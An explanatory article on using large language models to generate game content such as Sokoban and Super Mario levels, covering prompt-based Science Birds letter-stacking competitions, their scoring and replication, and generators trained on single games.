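# Large language models as zero-shot generators of game content

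## What it means to generate game content from a prompt

A video game's content is the material its program runs: levels, rules, characters, quests, dialogue, pictures and sounds. Procedural content generation means making this content by algorithm instead of by hand. The practice is nearly as old as the video game industry. *Beneath Apple Manor* (1978) and *Rogue* (1980) built their dungeons this way.

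Large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, have added a method of generating game content that requires very little from the user. Someone types a request in ordinary words, such as for a puzzle level with three boxes, and the model returns a level. The same model can also return a set of rules, a quest or the code of a complete game. Such a model is general-purpose, because its developers trained it on a broad range of text and code rather than on the game in question. Generation is zero-shot when the request contains only an instruction, with no worked examples, and the model has had no training for that game.

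### Generators before language models

*Procedural Content Generation in Games* (Farrokhi Maleki and Zhao, 2024) sorts content into five kinds: building blocks such as textures and objects, the space where play happens, scenarios (stories, quests, puzzles), the design itself (rules and goals), and derived content such as news reports inside the game world. Levels get the most attention, with 102 of the 207 reviewed papers from 2019 to 2023 dealing with them. Five papers used a language model before 2023, and fifteen did in 2023.

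The older methods differ in what the designer has to supply. In a hand-written generator, a programmer writes the rules that turn random numbers into rooms and corridors, or that expand a word like "dungeon" into an entrance, a locked door and a key. In search guided by a quality score, a program scores a batch of candidate levels and replaces the worst with randomly altered copies of the best, over many rounds. In constraint solving, the designer states conditions that every level must meet, and a program looks for an arrangement of tiles that meets them all. A generator can also learn from existing levels, by fitting a statistical model to a collection and drawing new levels from it. Or it can learn from reward, by changing a level step by step and collecting points whenever the level improves by the designer's measure.

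Each of these methods has a drawback. Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, point out that search takes a lot of computation every time it generates content, while learning from levels moves that computation into training and needs enough levels to train on. Learning from reward needs no levels, but Earle, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Controllable Content Generators*, observed that users lost control over the output, and tried to restore it. A domain-trained system is a generator or player whose training data or reward comes from one game or a small family of games. Such systems are the natural alternative to a general-purpose model.

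### A level as a string of characters

Much game content is text already, or turns into text easily. A tile level is a level stored as a grid in which each character stands for one kind of square. Here is one for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goals and can never pull them:

```
#######
#--.--#
#-----#
#--$--#
#--@--#
#######
```

The # is wall, the hyphen is floor, the full stop is the goal, the dollar sign is a box and the @ is the player. Two steps up solve it. A language model, though, handles the level as one string, shown here with a slash for each line break:

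`#######/#--.--#/#-----#/#--$--#/#--@--#/#######`

The player stands directly below the box on the board but comes eight places after it in the string, where the squares to the left and right of the box are one place away. This gap grows with the width of the board. In *Super Mario as a String*, Summerville and Mateas (2016) trained an older kind of neural network on *Super Mario* levels, whose rows are 200 to 500 tiles long, so they wrote the levels out column by column. That order also separates neighbouring tiles. In their example, the left and right halves of a pipe, which are next to each other on the screen, had 17 tiles between them in the string, or 7 if the order snaked up one column and down the next.

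The order matters because of how a model writes. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, it works in tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few characters. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a score $u_i$ to every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}},$$

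draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again. The number $\tau$ is the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four candidate tokens, the favourite has a probability of 0.44 at $\tau = 1$, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. A low temperature therefore yields much the same level every time, and a higher one yields more variety along with more unlikely tiles.

In the Sokoban level above, the model writes the goal 16 characters before the box. It can't move the goal afterwards unless it first drafts the level in its reasoning and then copies out a corrected version. Copying can also introduce errors. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat strings of two symbols exactly. Accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer strings, and it dropped as the strings became more repetitive.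 Their explanation is that a model finds an earlier stretch resembling what it has just written and continues as that stretch did, rather than counting to the matching position. This goes wrong when many stretches look alike, as rows of floor and wall do. A *Super Mario* level of 200 columns has roughly 3,000 characters, which is within the lengths they tested. They did not test game levels, but it is a reasonable guess that the same problem occurs there.

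According to *SubTokenTest* (2026), tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often merge runs of spaces or fuse a separator with the cell beside it, so a model has to work out which characters line up vertically. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) reported that accuracy on word-search grids fell much more steeply without spaces between letters, because the tokenizer then split the rows into small clumps of letters.

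All this still matters a good deal for small models. In *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model to compute the next state of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell depends on its neighbours. When the model received the grid as text, its accuracy fell from 86.5% on 4×4 grids to 46.6% on 8×8 grids. A related model that received the same grids as images stayed above 99%.

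The strongest recent models can mostly read game boards given as text, at least small ones. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could report the row and column of a marked cell in a Sokoban board. GPT-6.1 was right 99.2% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash every time, while the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct was right 24.6% of the time. But GPT-6.1 solved only 66.2% of whole levels in a single reply, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 80.0%. Planning on a board is a separate skill from reading it, and making a good puzzle requires something close to planning.

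### Four things that go by the name "zero-shot"

Today's vocabulary follows *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the model GPT-3 and ordered ways of using a model by how much task-specific data each one needs. In the strict sense, zero-shot generation is a single reply to an instruction given without examples. If the prompt also contains worked examples, such as three existing levels, the setting is few-shot; Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples. Fine-tuning, unlike either of these, changes the model itself by continuing its training on examples of one task or game, typically thousands or more.

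Game generation often uses another setting that their scheme leaves out, in which the model works in a loop with other programs. The model issues tool calls, which are structured commands that make a program do something, such as place a tile. One useful tool is a solver, a search program that tests whether a level can be completed by trying to complete it. The result goes back to the model, which tries again.

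People have called all four of these zero-shot. Brown and colleagues noted in a footnote that "zero-shot transfer" was ambiguous, since writers used it for any method that left the model's weights unchanged, even one with examples in the prompt. Applying the term to the loop broadens it further. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes *Saltline*, a first-person shooter for the browser. Claude Fable 5.2 built the first version from one prompt in about eight hours without human feedback. The prompt included no examples, but the model needed more than one reply to build the game.

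Feedback between turns can raise a model's score. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-6.1 make up to three moves at a time and gave it the updated board after each turn, its success rate on the text versions of the same Sokoban levels rose from 66.2% to 85.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained only four points. This test measured playing rather than level design, but a comparison of two generators means little if it doesn't disclose that only one had a feedback loop.

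In strict zero-shot use, the prompt contains no examples, but the model's general training data may well have included *Super Mario* levels, walkthroughs and Sokoban solutions. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from its prompt or recognises a pattern from training.

### The model's job inside the generator

Apart from how people prompt a model, there is the matter of which part of the work it does. Hart (2026), in *Toward a Taxonomy of LLM Roles and Interaction Patterns*, proposes four roles:

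- A *generator* writes the content, which goes into the game with little or no reworking. Models that write Sokoban levels after training on that one game belong here.
- A *parser* translates the request for another program. In the educational game *Future Worlds*, the model turns a description into four values, and a conventional level generator builds from those.
- An *evaluator* judges content without altering it. The system Word2World uses a model to assess whether a generated world is playable.
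- An *orchestrator* directs other programs. In Agentic PCG, a model edits levels by sending commands to conventional generation tools.

One model can hold several roles in turn, which Hart calls hybrid functionality. Word2World's model, for example, writes the world and later judges it. A generator differs from a parser in how directly its output reaches the player, but that line can be hard to draw. In the system LLMGG, the model writes rules in a game description language, a small formal language for stating a game's objects, rules and levels, which an interpreter program then runs. Hart calls this model a parser in one table and mainly a generator in another. The scheme is based on one person's reading of nine papers from 2023 and 2024. Seven of the nine use the model mainly as a generator and none as an orchestrator; Agentic PCG is a later addition.

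Hart's roles describe how the content is produced. The earlier *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) lists roles as a player or developer would encounter them, including opponent, non-player character, game master and designer. A model can have a role from each list at once. For example, a model acting as game master may be a generator, in Hart's sense, throughout the game.

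### Playability, control, consistency and diversity

Content is playable if it loads in the game and some legal sequence of moves completes it. Moving the box in the Sokoban level above two squares to the right, so that its row reads `#----$#`, makes the level unplayable. The box now touches the right-hand wall, and the player would have to stand inside that wall to push it away. The box can therefore only slide up and down, and the goal is in the middle column. The level still fits a request for one box and one goal. On a board this small, a solver can try every position, so if it finds no solution, none exists. On a long platform level, the checker is usually an artificial player, which may fail on a level that can be completed.

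Control is how closely the output matches what the user asked for. If a designer asks for a level with five enemies and gets one with two, the level may be playable, but it fails on control. Countable properties like this are the easy case. Khalifa and colleagues measure control over them as the share of outputs whose value falls within an allowed range of the one requested. If the request is for a level that feels lonely, a human or another model has to judge the result. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of whether any prompt could have produced the desired output. They call an output reachable if some series of prompts leads to it, and a model controllable over a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting prompt. On simple text and image tasks, none of them games, they found that models seldom met this standard and that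 results varied with the model and the task.

Consistency is the absence of contradiction, either between parts of the content or between what the model generates now and what it established earlier. A quest in which the blacksmith dies in the first scene and sells the player a sword in the third is inconsistent, even if it has the requested theme and the player can finish it. Gallotta and colleagues name two threats to consistency, the limited memory of language models and their tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. Both matter more the longer a game goes on.

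Diversity is how much repeated outputs for the same request differ, by a stated measure. A generator that returns one good level a hundred times meets the requirements for playability and control but has no diversity, while one that scatters tiles at random produces varied levels that fail on playability and control. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) gives a practical reason for wanting both quality and diversity, which is that bad content can make a game unbeatable and monotonous content wears players out. The choice of measure affects which outputs count as diverse. In an example from Khalifa and colleagues, two mazes count as fully different if their solutions differ by at least five actions, so two mazes with quite different walls but the same route through them count as copies.

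### Two expectations

There are good reasons to expect that broad knowledge can replace game-specific data. Summerville and Mateas had 39 levels to train on, and most games have fewer or none, especially games that don't exist yet. A general-purpose model has already been trained on a great deal of code and writing about games. If that is enough, designers won't need a collection of levels or a hand-made quality score, and they can get usable content for a new game by describing it.

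The opposite expectation is that broad knowledge lacks the details that make content work in a particular game. It is easy to know that Sokoban has boxes and goals, but reading about puzzle games in general does not teach a model that a box against a particular wall can no longer reach a goal, because that depends on the rules and the board. Luo and colleagues lean this way in their survey, finding that broad pretraining opens up new interfaces "without removing game-specific structure".

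Famous games are a poor test for deciding between the two, because a model may do well on them thanks to the many discussions of them online. In 2024, Gallotta and colleagues raised this concern about Voyager, a system that used GPT-4 to play *Minecraft*, and considered its performance on obscure or unseen games an open question. Loops also complicate the comparison. If a model produces sound Sokoban levels with a solver checking each attempt, part of the knowledge of what works in Sokoban came from the solver.

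## Science Birds structures from prompts alone

The ChatGPT4PCG competitions of 2023 and 2024, and their successor LLMs4PCG in 2025, come close to isolating the effect of the prompt. The organisers choose the model and the scoring, and entrants compete by writing a prompt or, since 2024, a program that prompts the model. The task is to make the model stack blocks into the shape of a capital letter.

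The blocks are placed in Science Birds, a research clone of *Angry Birds*, a game in which players launch birds at structures to eliminate pigs. According to *From Unstable to Playable* (2025), most level generators for the clone use only rectangular blocks, upright or lying flat, because other shapes and angles tend to make structures collapse. The competitions keep that restriction but provide no birds to launch, so the levels can't be won or lost. They are tested on whether the structure stays up instead of whether the level is playable.

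### From prompt to picture

Under the ChatGPT4PCG rules for 2023, an entry went through six steps. Later editions changed only the details.

1. The organisers put a letter into the entrant's prompt, which could run to 900 words, and sent it to GPT-3.5. They did this ten times for each of the 26 capitals, always in a fresh conversation, so each entry had 260 replies.
2. The reply had to contain a series of commands, each of which drops one block onto a grid 20 squares wide and 16 high. A command specifies the block (a single square, an upright column of three squares or a flat row of three) and the horizontal position of its centre.
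3. A script cut out the commands, which had to stand between two sets of three backticks, the marks that set off code. A reply without those marks scored zero, however good its commands were.
4. Another script worked out where each block would come to rest and wrote a Science Birds level file.
5. Science Birds loaded the file and ran its physics for ten seconds. It counted the blocks that moved and took a black-on-white picture of whatever was there at the end.
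6. An image classifier, which is a neural network trained to recognise letters, assigned the picture a probability for each letter.

### Three towers by hand

*Prompt Wrangling* (Karkaj, Nelson et al., 2024) reproduces one of GPT-3.5's replies for the letter A. The reply has six commands: a flat row centred on position 2, an upright column at position 1, another at position 3, then the same three again. The left-hand drawing shows where the blocks land, with # for a block and a full stop for an empty square.

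```
GPT-3.5's reply   Same drops, reversed   An F

#.#               ###                    ###
#.#               #.#                    #..
#.#               #.#                    #..
###               #.#                    #..
#.#               ###                    ###
#.#               #.#                    #..
#.#               #.#                    #..
###               #.#                    #..
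```

This is an upside-down A. It should be stable, since every bar lies on the ground or on two legs, but it doesn't look like an A. The commands follow the order in which a person would describe the letter, starting with the crossbar at the top, but the first block dropped ends up at the bottom. Running the same six drops in reverse order produces an upright A. The problem resembles the one with the Sokoban string, where the model had to write the goal before the box.

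The F has the opposite fault. It takes four drops (column, row, column, row), with each row one position to the right of the columns. It is a clear F on the grid, and the conversion script accepts it because every block has something underneath. But the top row is three squares wide and rests on one square at its left end. Its centre of gravity lies half a square beyond the edge of its support, so it tips over and falls on the arm below. If only the lowest column stays in place, three of the four blocks have moved. The camera takes its picture after the ten seconds are up, so the classifier gets an image of the rubble, and the collapse lowers the entry's score for both stability and resemblance to the letter.

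### The score, and a prompt that contained the answers

Stability is the share of blocks that did not move, and similarity is the probability that the classifier gives to the letter requested:

$$\mathrm{sta}=\frac{\text{total blocks}-\text{moving blocks}}{\text{total blocks}},\qquad \mathrm{sim}=p_{\text{target}}.$$

The F above would get a stability of 0.25. In 2023 the score of one reply was

$$\mathrm{trial}=w_j\times\mathrm{sta}\times\mathrm{sim},$$

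where $w_j$ is a weight for letter $j$. The weight multiplies two factors, one minus the average stability and one minus the average similarity of that letter over all entries, and neither factor can fall below 1/26. Letters that most entrants got wrong therefore count for more. The organisers averaged the trial scores over the ten replies and then over the 26 letters, and finally rescaled the results so that all entries together added up to 100. An entry's score thus depends on who else took part, and scores from different years aren't comparable.

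The 2023 competition received eighteen prompts, of which fifteen met the rules. The organisers' own entry scored 47.8 of the 100 points, the official winner, a team called dereventsolve, scored 31.2, and the third-place entry scored 4.8. The two leading prompts each contained a ready-made list of commands for every letter and instructed the model to act as a data store and return the entry for the letter requested, so GPT-3.5 was looking up towers rather than designing them.

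This is why the second edition scored diversity as well. Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT4PCG 2 Competition*, wanted to discourage prompts that return the same structure every time. For each of the ten replies to a letter they took $\mathbf v$, the classifier's list of probabilities for all the letters, and computed the average distance between the lists over the 45 possible pairs:

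$$\mathrm{div}=\frac{1}{45}\sum_{a<b}\left(1-\frac{\mathbf v_a\cdot\mathbf v_b}{\lVert\mathbf v_a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v_b\rVert}\right).$$

An entry's score for a letter became the average trial score multiplied by this number, and the letter's weight now included a third factor for diversity.

The formula can score less legible towers higher because it measures distance between the classifier's probabilities rather than between the towers. Suppose two towers for T each get a probability of 0.9 for T, with the remaining 0.1 going to I in one case and to Y in the other. Their distance is $1-0.81/0.82$, or about 0.012. If the probabilities were instead half T and half I for one tower and half T and half Y for the other, the distance would be 0.5. Similarity times diversity is about 0.011 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. Ten towers that the classifier assigned to T with probability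 1 would score zero, even if they looked quite different.

When Taveekitworachai and colleagues rescored the 2023 entries, the dereventsolve prompt dropped from second place to twelfth, while the organisers' entry stayed first. They attribute this to dereventsolve's wording producing more accurate retrieval, while the organisers' wording led GPT-3.5 to make more mistakes when copying the stored commands. The diversity of the organisers' entry seems to have come partly from these copying errors.

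Karkaj and colleagues also replaced the classifier. The old one was trained on handwriting, which looks little like a pile of rectangular blocks. When they gave it an easily recognisable A made of blocks, it assigned a probability of 0.99 to H and 0.00 to A. On 130 letters that people had built in Science Birds, the old classifier was right 45% of the time and the new one, trained on computer fonts, was right 82% of the time. With the new classifier, the organisers' entry still came first, AdrienTeam and Soda came second and third with prompts that included a few worked examples, and dereventsolve recovered to fourth. The 2023 ranking therefore partly reflected the old classifier's errors.

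### What a change of wording did in 2024

The second edition used a newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of January 2024, and accepted Python programs in place of plain prompts. A program could hold a conversation of several turns and call outside tools, within 120 seconds and 25,000 tokens per trial, but it could not edit the model's final answer. To show entrants what was possible, Taveekitworachai and colleagues ran seven prompting techniques against each other, with ten trials per letter:

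| Technique | What it adds to the plain instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Second turn | A follow-up message about the output format | 0.0049 |
| Few-shot | One worked example each for G, Q and S | 0.0028 |
| Tree of thoughts | Two candidate drafts at each of two steps, which the model itself rates | 0.0012 |
| Null-shot with reasoning | A phrase meant to exploit the model's tendency to make things up, plus a call for reasoning | 0.0008 |
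| Null-shot | The same kind of phrase without the reasoning | 0.0006 |
| Reasoning | A phrase asking for step-by-step thought | 0.0002 |
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 0.0000 |

The plain instruction ranked last and the same instruction with a reminder about format ranked first, so the main obstacle was evidently that GPT-3.5 kept failing to put its commands where the script would find them. The few-shot prompt did well only on the three letters it had examples for and on I, which GPT-3.5 built by stacking single squares without having been shown how.

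A second experiment varied only the name of the command. Neither `ab_drop`, the 2023 name, nor `falling_block` led to any correctly formatted replies in this test. Two versions of `drop_block`, which differed in one parameter name, did lead to some. The version with `x_position` scored 0.0002 and the one with `block_position` scored 0.0001, so the organisers adopted the first. Except for I-shaped towers, though, all of these scores are close to zero, and a gap of 0.0001 could come from a few lucky replies. The finding that `ab_drop` and `falling_block` produced nothing usable is firmer.

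None of the seven techniques ran the physics simulation between turns, so the model got no feedback when its tower fell. Programs that give the model this feedback are a different kind of generator.

### Rerunning the competition

With results this sensitive, ten replies per letter may not be enough to rank prompts. About six months after the 2023 competition, Karkaj and colleagues reran the fifteen qualifying prompts through the original scripts, once with ten replies per letter and once with a hundred (2,600 replies per prompt).

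The two reruns ranked all fifteen prompts in the same order, with similar scores. Ten replies were enough. But the reruns did not agree with the competition:

| Prompt | Competition | Rerun, 10 replies | Rerun, 100 replies | Raw score as entered | Raw score without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Organizer | 47.84 | 33.58 | 33.71 | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| dereventsolve | 31.15 | 20.75 | 20.34 | 0.395 | 0.000 |
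| Prompt_Wranglers | 0.00 | 14.34 | 14.06 | 0.289 | 0.054 |
| hachi | 1.57 | 13.11 | 12.18 | 0.260 | 0.028 |
| Soda | 4.76 | 3.42 | 3.87 | 0.088 | 0.074 |

Two prompts rose sharply, Prompt_Wranglers from 14th place to third and hachi from ninth to fourth. Prompt_Wranglers was Karkaj and colleagues' own entry, and its original score of zero was part of the reason they did the replication. They traced the zero to missing backticks, which GPT-3.5 had left out during the competition but included six months later in response to the same prompt. They could not explain hachi's rise because nobody had kept the original replies. The top two scores fell, but the drop is smaller than it looks because all scores must add up to 100 and the two rising prompts now made up a larger share. The ratio between first and second place hardly changed.

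Taking more samples on the same day would not have caught this, because even a hundred replies show only how a prompt performs with the model version the company is serving that day. Karkaj and colleagues queried only GPT-3.5, so they did not test whether prompts carry over to other models. The change they found in that one model over six months suggests that prompts may carry over poorly, especially those whose success depends on a model's formatting habits.

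Their other experiment came closer to zero-shot generation by removing the worked towers from the prompts and leaving the general explanations. They measured a raw score, stability times similarity, without the weights and rescaling. The two leading prompts fell to zero. The best prompt without examples, Soda, scored 0.074, about 12% of the best original prompt's score.

Even that figure flatters the generator somewhat. Imagine a prompt that produces the same solid tower whatever letter it receives. The classifier's probabilities for that tower add up to one across the alphabet, so its average similarity over the 26 letters is 1/26, or 0.038, and its stability is 1. Assuming the classifier chooses among the capitals only, a generator that ignores the request altogether gets a raw score of 0.038. Six of the fifteen stripped prompts did better than this, none by more than a factor of two. (Replies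 in the wrong format also pull the averages down, so some of the prompts may have been better at stacking than they appear.)

Adding the examples back one letter at a time raised the score roughly linearly. GPT-3.5 was mostly reproducing the letters it had been given. If it had been learning how to stack, the first few examples should also have helped with the letters still missing, and the score would have risen faster at first.

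### Open-weight models in 2025

The third edition responded to the versioning problem by moving to models whose weights anyone can download and keep, since nobody outside the company can tell when a closed model changes (LLMs4PCG, 2025). The organisers capped the size at 32 billion parameters so that entrants with modest hardware could take part. According to LLMs4PCG's *Evaluation*, the models were Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and Phi-3 14B, and each program faced ten trials per letter on each model, or 780 replies in total. Adding up the three scores rewards programs that work across models, although a program could still win by doing very well on one of them.

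The organisers reported that all three models had outperformed the GPT-3.5 of the 2024 edition on this task, but gave no figures. They compared the models before the contest, so the result doesn't show whether a prompt tuned for Qwen would also work on Phi-3. They also revised the diversity measure to compare the classifier's internal representations of the pictures instead of its final probabilities. This should reduce the conflict between diversity and similarity, since the classifier can label two towers as Ts with certainty and still represent them differently.

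Sampling also caused a problem in the LLMs4PCG competition, whose software passed the same random seed to every trial (*Changelog*, 2025). A seed fixes the random draws a model uses to pick tokens, so on systems that fully implement seeding, all ten replies were identical and the diversity score was zero regardless of the prompt. The organisers fixed this in May 2025 by deriving a new seed for each trial from a master seed.

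### How far wording reaches

The entrants' wording had most control over the form of the reply. It could get the model to put commands in the right place with the right syntax, and on GPT-3.5 this alone separated first from last among otherwise identical instructions. Prompts could also include finished designs, which the model copied with some errors. Most 2023 prompts scored around 80% or more for stability, but a few blocks lying on the ground are also stable. Legibility was harder to achieve. Most prompts averaged between zero and 20% similarity, and no general explanation of the grid got GPT-3.5 to work out from scratch how to make most letters both stable and legible.

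GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and the strongest current ones can read small text boards almost without error, so its scores can't be assumed to hold for them. No one appears to have published results for the letter task on a model from 2026. Luo and colleagues still give the competition as their example of design under physical constraints.

The closest recent evidence is *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026), a study of toy bricks in which general-purpose models failed when asked directly for a stable structure in a given shape. A model fine-tuned on examples reproduced the shape with an overlap of 0.81, but its bricks collided or barely held together. Further training by reward made 99% of its structures free of collisions and raised the overlap to as much as 0.91. This task is harder than stacking three kinds of block into an L, and the models had to answer without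 any physics check. Still, the results suggest that prompts alone were not yet enough for physical construction in the spring of 2026, and that fine-tuning on examples was not enough either.

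## Sokoban and Super Mario levels from models trained on one game

A developer whose game already has levels can train a model on them instead of describing the game in a prompt. Researchers have done this repeatedly with Sokoban and *Super Mario Bros.*, so results on these two games are a good baseline for judging general-purpose models.

### One wall, two rows away

The two Sokoban levels below differ by a single wall. The symbols are the same as before, with $ for a box and the full stop for the goal.

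```
Solvable     Unsolvable

#######      #######
#-----#      #--#--#
#-###-#      #-###-#
#--$.@#      #--$.@#
#######      #######
```

In both levels the box must move one square to the right, so the player has to get to its left side. In the first level the player goes through the top corridor and pushes the box, which takes ten moves. In the second level a wall blocks the corridor, so the player can reach the box only from the right, and pushing it from there moves it away from the goal and into a corner.

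The extra wall is two rows above the box, and the nine squares centred on the box are identical in the two levels. A generator could learn exactly which tiles usually sit next to which and still produce the second level. The level generator in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) discards levels with a box in a wall corner before it runs a solver, but this simple filter would miss the second level because its box doesn't start in a corner.

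A solver does find the fault. Baghal (2026), in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion*, describes an efficient solver that branches only on pushes and treats all the squares the player can walk to as one position. In the second level, it would find three possible places for the box, none of them the goal, and stop. Larger levels can be far harder to check because the shortest solution to a Sokoban level can be exponentially long. *SokoBench* (2026) uses the game to test planning in language models because of this difficulty. Researchers often limit the solver's work and count a level as a failure if the solver reaches the limit.

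### GPT-2 with and without pretraining

In *Level Generation Through Large Language Models*, Todd, Earle and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on Boxoban, a collection of 438,000 computer-generated Sokoban levels, each ten squares by ten with four boxes. To see whether general knowledge would help, they compared a version pretrained on web pages, one pretrained on 1.6 million pieces of Java code, and one that started from random weights.

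Todd and colleagues' main measure was the share of generated levels that were well formed, were solved by a search program within 150,000 steps, and differed by roughly five or more single-character edits from every training level and from the other levels counted. The web-text version and the Java version each scored 53%. The version with no pretraining scored 56%, a gap that Todd and colleagues attribute to chance. They suggest that all three models had to learn Sokoban levels from scratch because the levels are so unlike English or Java.

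The amount of training data mattered much more. Todd and colleagues retrained the web-text version on random slices of Boxoban, and then tried 282 puzzles from Microban, a set by one human designer. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on Microban.

| Training levels | Model | Novel | Playable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 438 from Boxoban | GPT-2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 4,380 from Boxoban | GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
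| 43,800 from Boxoban | GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| All 438,000 | GPT-2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Microban, 282 | GPT-2 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Microban, 282 | GPT-3 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Microban plus flipped and rotated copies | GPT-2 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Microban plus flipped and rotated copies | GPT-3 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

On Boxoban, the model trained on the smallest slice of the data had the highest playability because it copied its training levels, which were all solvable. Playability alone is therefore a poor measure of a generator trained on few levels.

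GPT-3 trained on Microban and its flipped and rotated copies did almost as well as GPT-2 trained on all of Boxoban. This is encouraging for anyone with a small collection of levels, but it comes from a single training run, and GPT-3 is both larger than GPT-2 and pretrained on a wider range of text. Todd and colleagues also warn that a level that differs from those in the training set could still be a copy of another published puzzle in the model's pretraining data.

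### Empty squares and solution length

Todd and colleagues also tried to control what GPT-2 produced. They put a label in front of each training level, giving either the share of empty squares or the number of moves in the solution. After training, they gave GPT-2 only a label and had it generate the level.

GPT-2 matched the requested share of empty squares every time, to within one square. But only 17% of levels came within five moves of the requested solution length, which is no better than chance because most lengths in the training data fall in a narrow band. The levels were as playable and novel as before, so GPT-2 failed only at following the solution-length label.

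Finding the share of empty squares only takes counting, and a model writing row by row can in principle keep a running count and adjust the remaining rows. Finding the length of the solution requires solving the puzzle. In the pair of levels above, the extra wall lowers the share of empty squares from 26% to 23% but makes a level with a ten-move solution unsolvable.

Earle and colleagues did control solution length, on small Sokoban boards, by training a generator with reinforcement learning to bring the length closer to a target. After each change to the board, a solver measures the length, and the generator receives a signal that the solution is too short, too long or right. The solver does this both during and after training, whereas GPT-2 would have had to compute the length internally.

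### Generators that learn from reward

The method goes back to *PCGRL* (2020), in which Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues trained three variants on Sokoban. Two produced solvable levels 86.7% and 88.3% of the time. The third, which could edit any square on the board at any time, did so 67.5% of the time. Most of the levels were easy, with solutions of under 18 moves. The researchers attributed this partly to the solver used to compute the reward, which examined only about 5,000 positions to stay fast and so could handle only simple puzzles.

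Repeated measurement takes a lot of computation on larger maps. In *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Earle, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reduced this computation by letting two or three copies of the generator edit a map at once between measurements. On a maze task, the teams also did better than a single generator on map shapes not seen in training.

Levels built only for reward can also be ugly, because the reward doesn't measure looks. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues, 2026) combines reward with examples for *Lode Runner*, a platform game about collecting gold. A program works out from existing levels which small tile patterns may sit side by side, and the generator can choose only patterns that fit. Training rewards the generator for levels in which the player can reach the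 gold. The best of these generators made levels that looked right and worked, although the method was sensitive to its settings.

### Sixty rooms and twelve levels

A game still in development has far fewer than 438,000 levels. For *Practical PCG Through Large Language Models*, Nasir and Togelius (2023) worked with the developers of *Metavoidal*, a game about a drummer fighting his way out of a church full of monsters. The developers had 60 hand-made rooms.

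They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 60 rooms, each with a prompt stating its size, its main tiles and the share of patterned floor. The model then generated 100 rooms. They picked the ten easiest to repair, fixed them by hand, added the ones that passed their tests to the training data, and trained again. They repeated this until they had 60 more rooms. Flipping, rotating and swapping floor patterns turned the 120 rooms into 840. The process then ran for five rounds without human help, adding each round's successful rooms to the training data. By the end, up to 37% of the generated rooms were both playable and novel.

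A room counted as "playable" if it followed a list of layout rules. For example, its width and height had to be even numbers, and obstacles along the path between doors had to be at least two tiles apart. A room could therefore fail for an odd width that a player would never notice. Half of the 120 rooms used for the automatic stage were drafts that a person had chosen and repaired. Nasir and Togelius did not run the process without that person, so we can't tell how much of the 37% depends on the repairs. The experiments cost $300 in total, presumably not counting human labour.

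Halina and Guzdial (2026), in *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning*, used only twelve Sokoban levels, each seven squares by seven, and no neural network. They recorded a solution to each level as a stack of boards, one per move. To make a new level, their program takes the player's route from one recording and searches the others for box movements that a player walking that route could have caused. It then fills in walls and floor around them. Because the program sets the solution before it places the walls, the fault in the example above can't occur. All 1,000 levels they kept were solvable, and no two were the same. The program discarded roughly 140 attempts that had no boxes, but each finished level took only about 0.025 seconds.

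### MarioGPT

*Super Mario Bros.* levels are easier to generate in one respect, since a misplaced block in the sky rarely matters, but they are long and there are few of them. *MarioGPT* (Sudhakaran, González-Duque et al., 2023) fine-tunes a reduced version of GPT-2 on 37 levels from the original game and its Japanese sequel. The model writes a level column by column, with the previous 50 columns as context.

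MarioGPT's prompts go through a separate text encoder, a model that turns words into a list of numbers. The encoder is BART, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, and Sudhakaran and colleagues left its weights unchanged. MarioGPT uses BART's numbers at every step while writing tiles. A typical prompt is "many pipes, no enemies, some blocks". A program made the training prompts by counting such features, with five pipes in 50 columns counted as "many". Because BART was pretrained on a lot of English, "a ton" worked much like "many", although no training prompt contained it.

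The training levels also had a route marked tile by tile, so MarioGPT generates a proposed route with each level. To test playability, Sudhakaran and colleagues ran a search agent on 250 generated levels, five times each because its performance varies slightly with the available computing power. The agent completed 88.4% of the levels, and only one of those needed a second attempt. It completed about 31% of levels from an older type of network, the type Summerville and Mateas had used. The agent's path differed from MarioGPT's proposed route by an average of about one tile in the levels it completed and 4.6 tiles in those it failed. Many of the failures probably came from proposed routes that ignored gravity, because the training routes came from a solver that modeled the game's physics only loosely.

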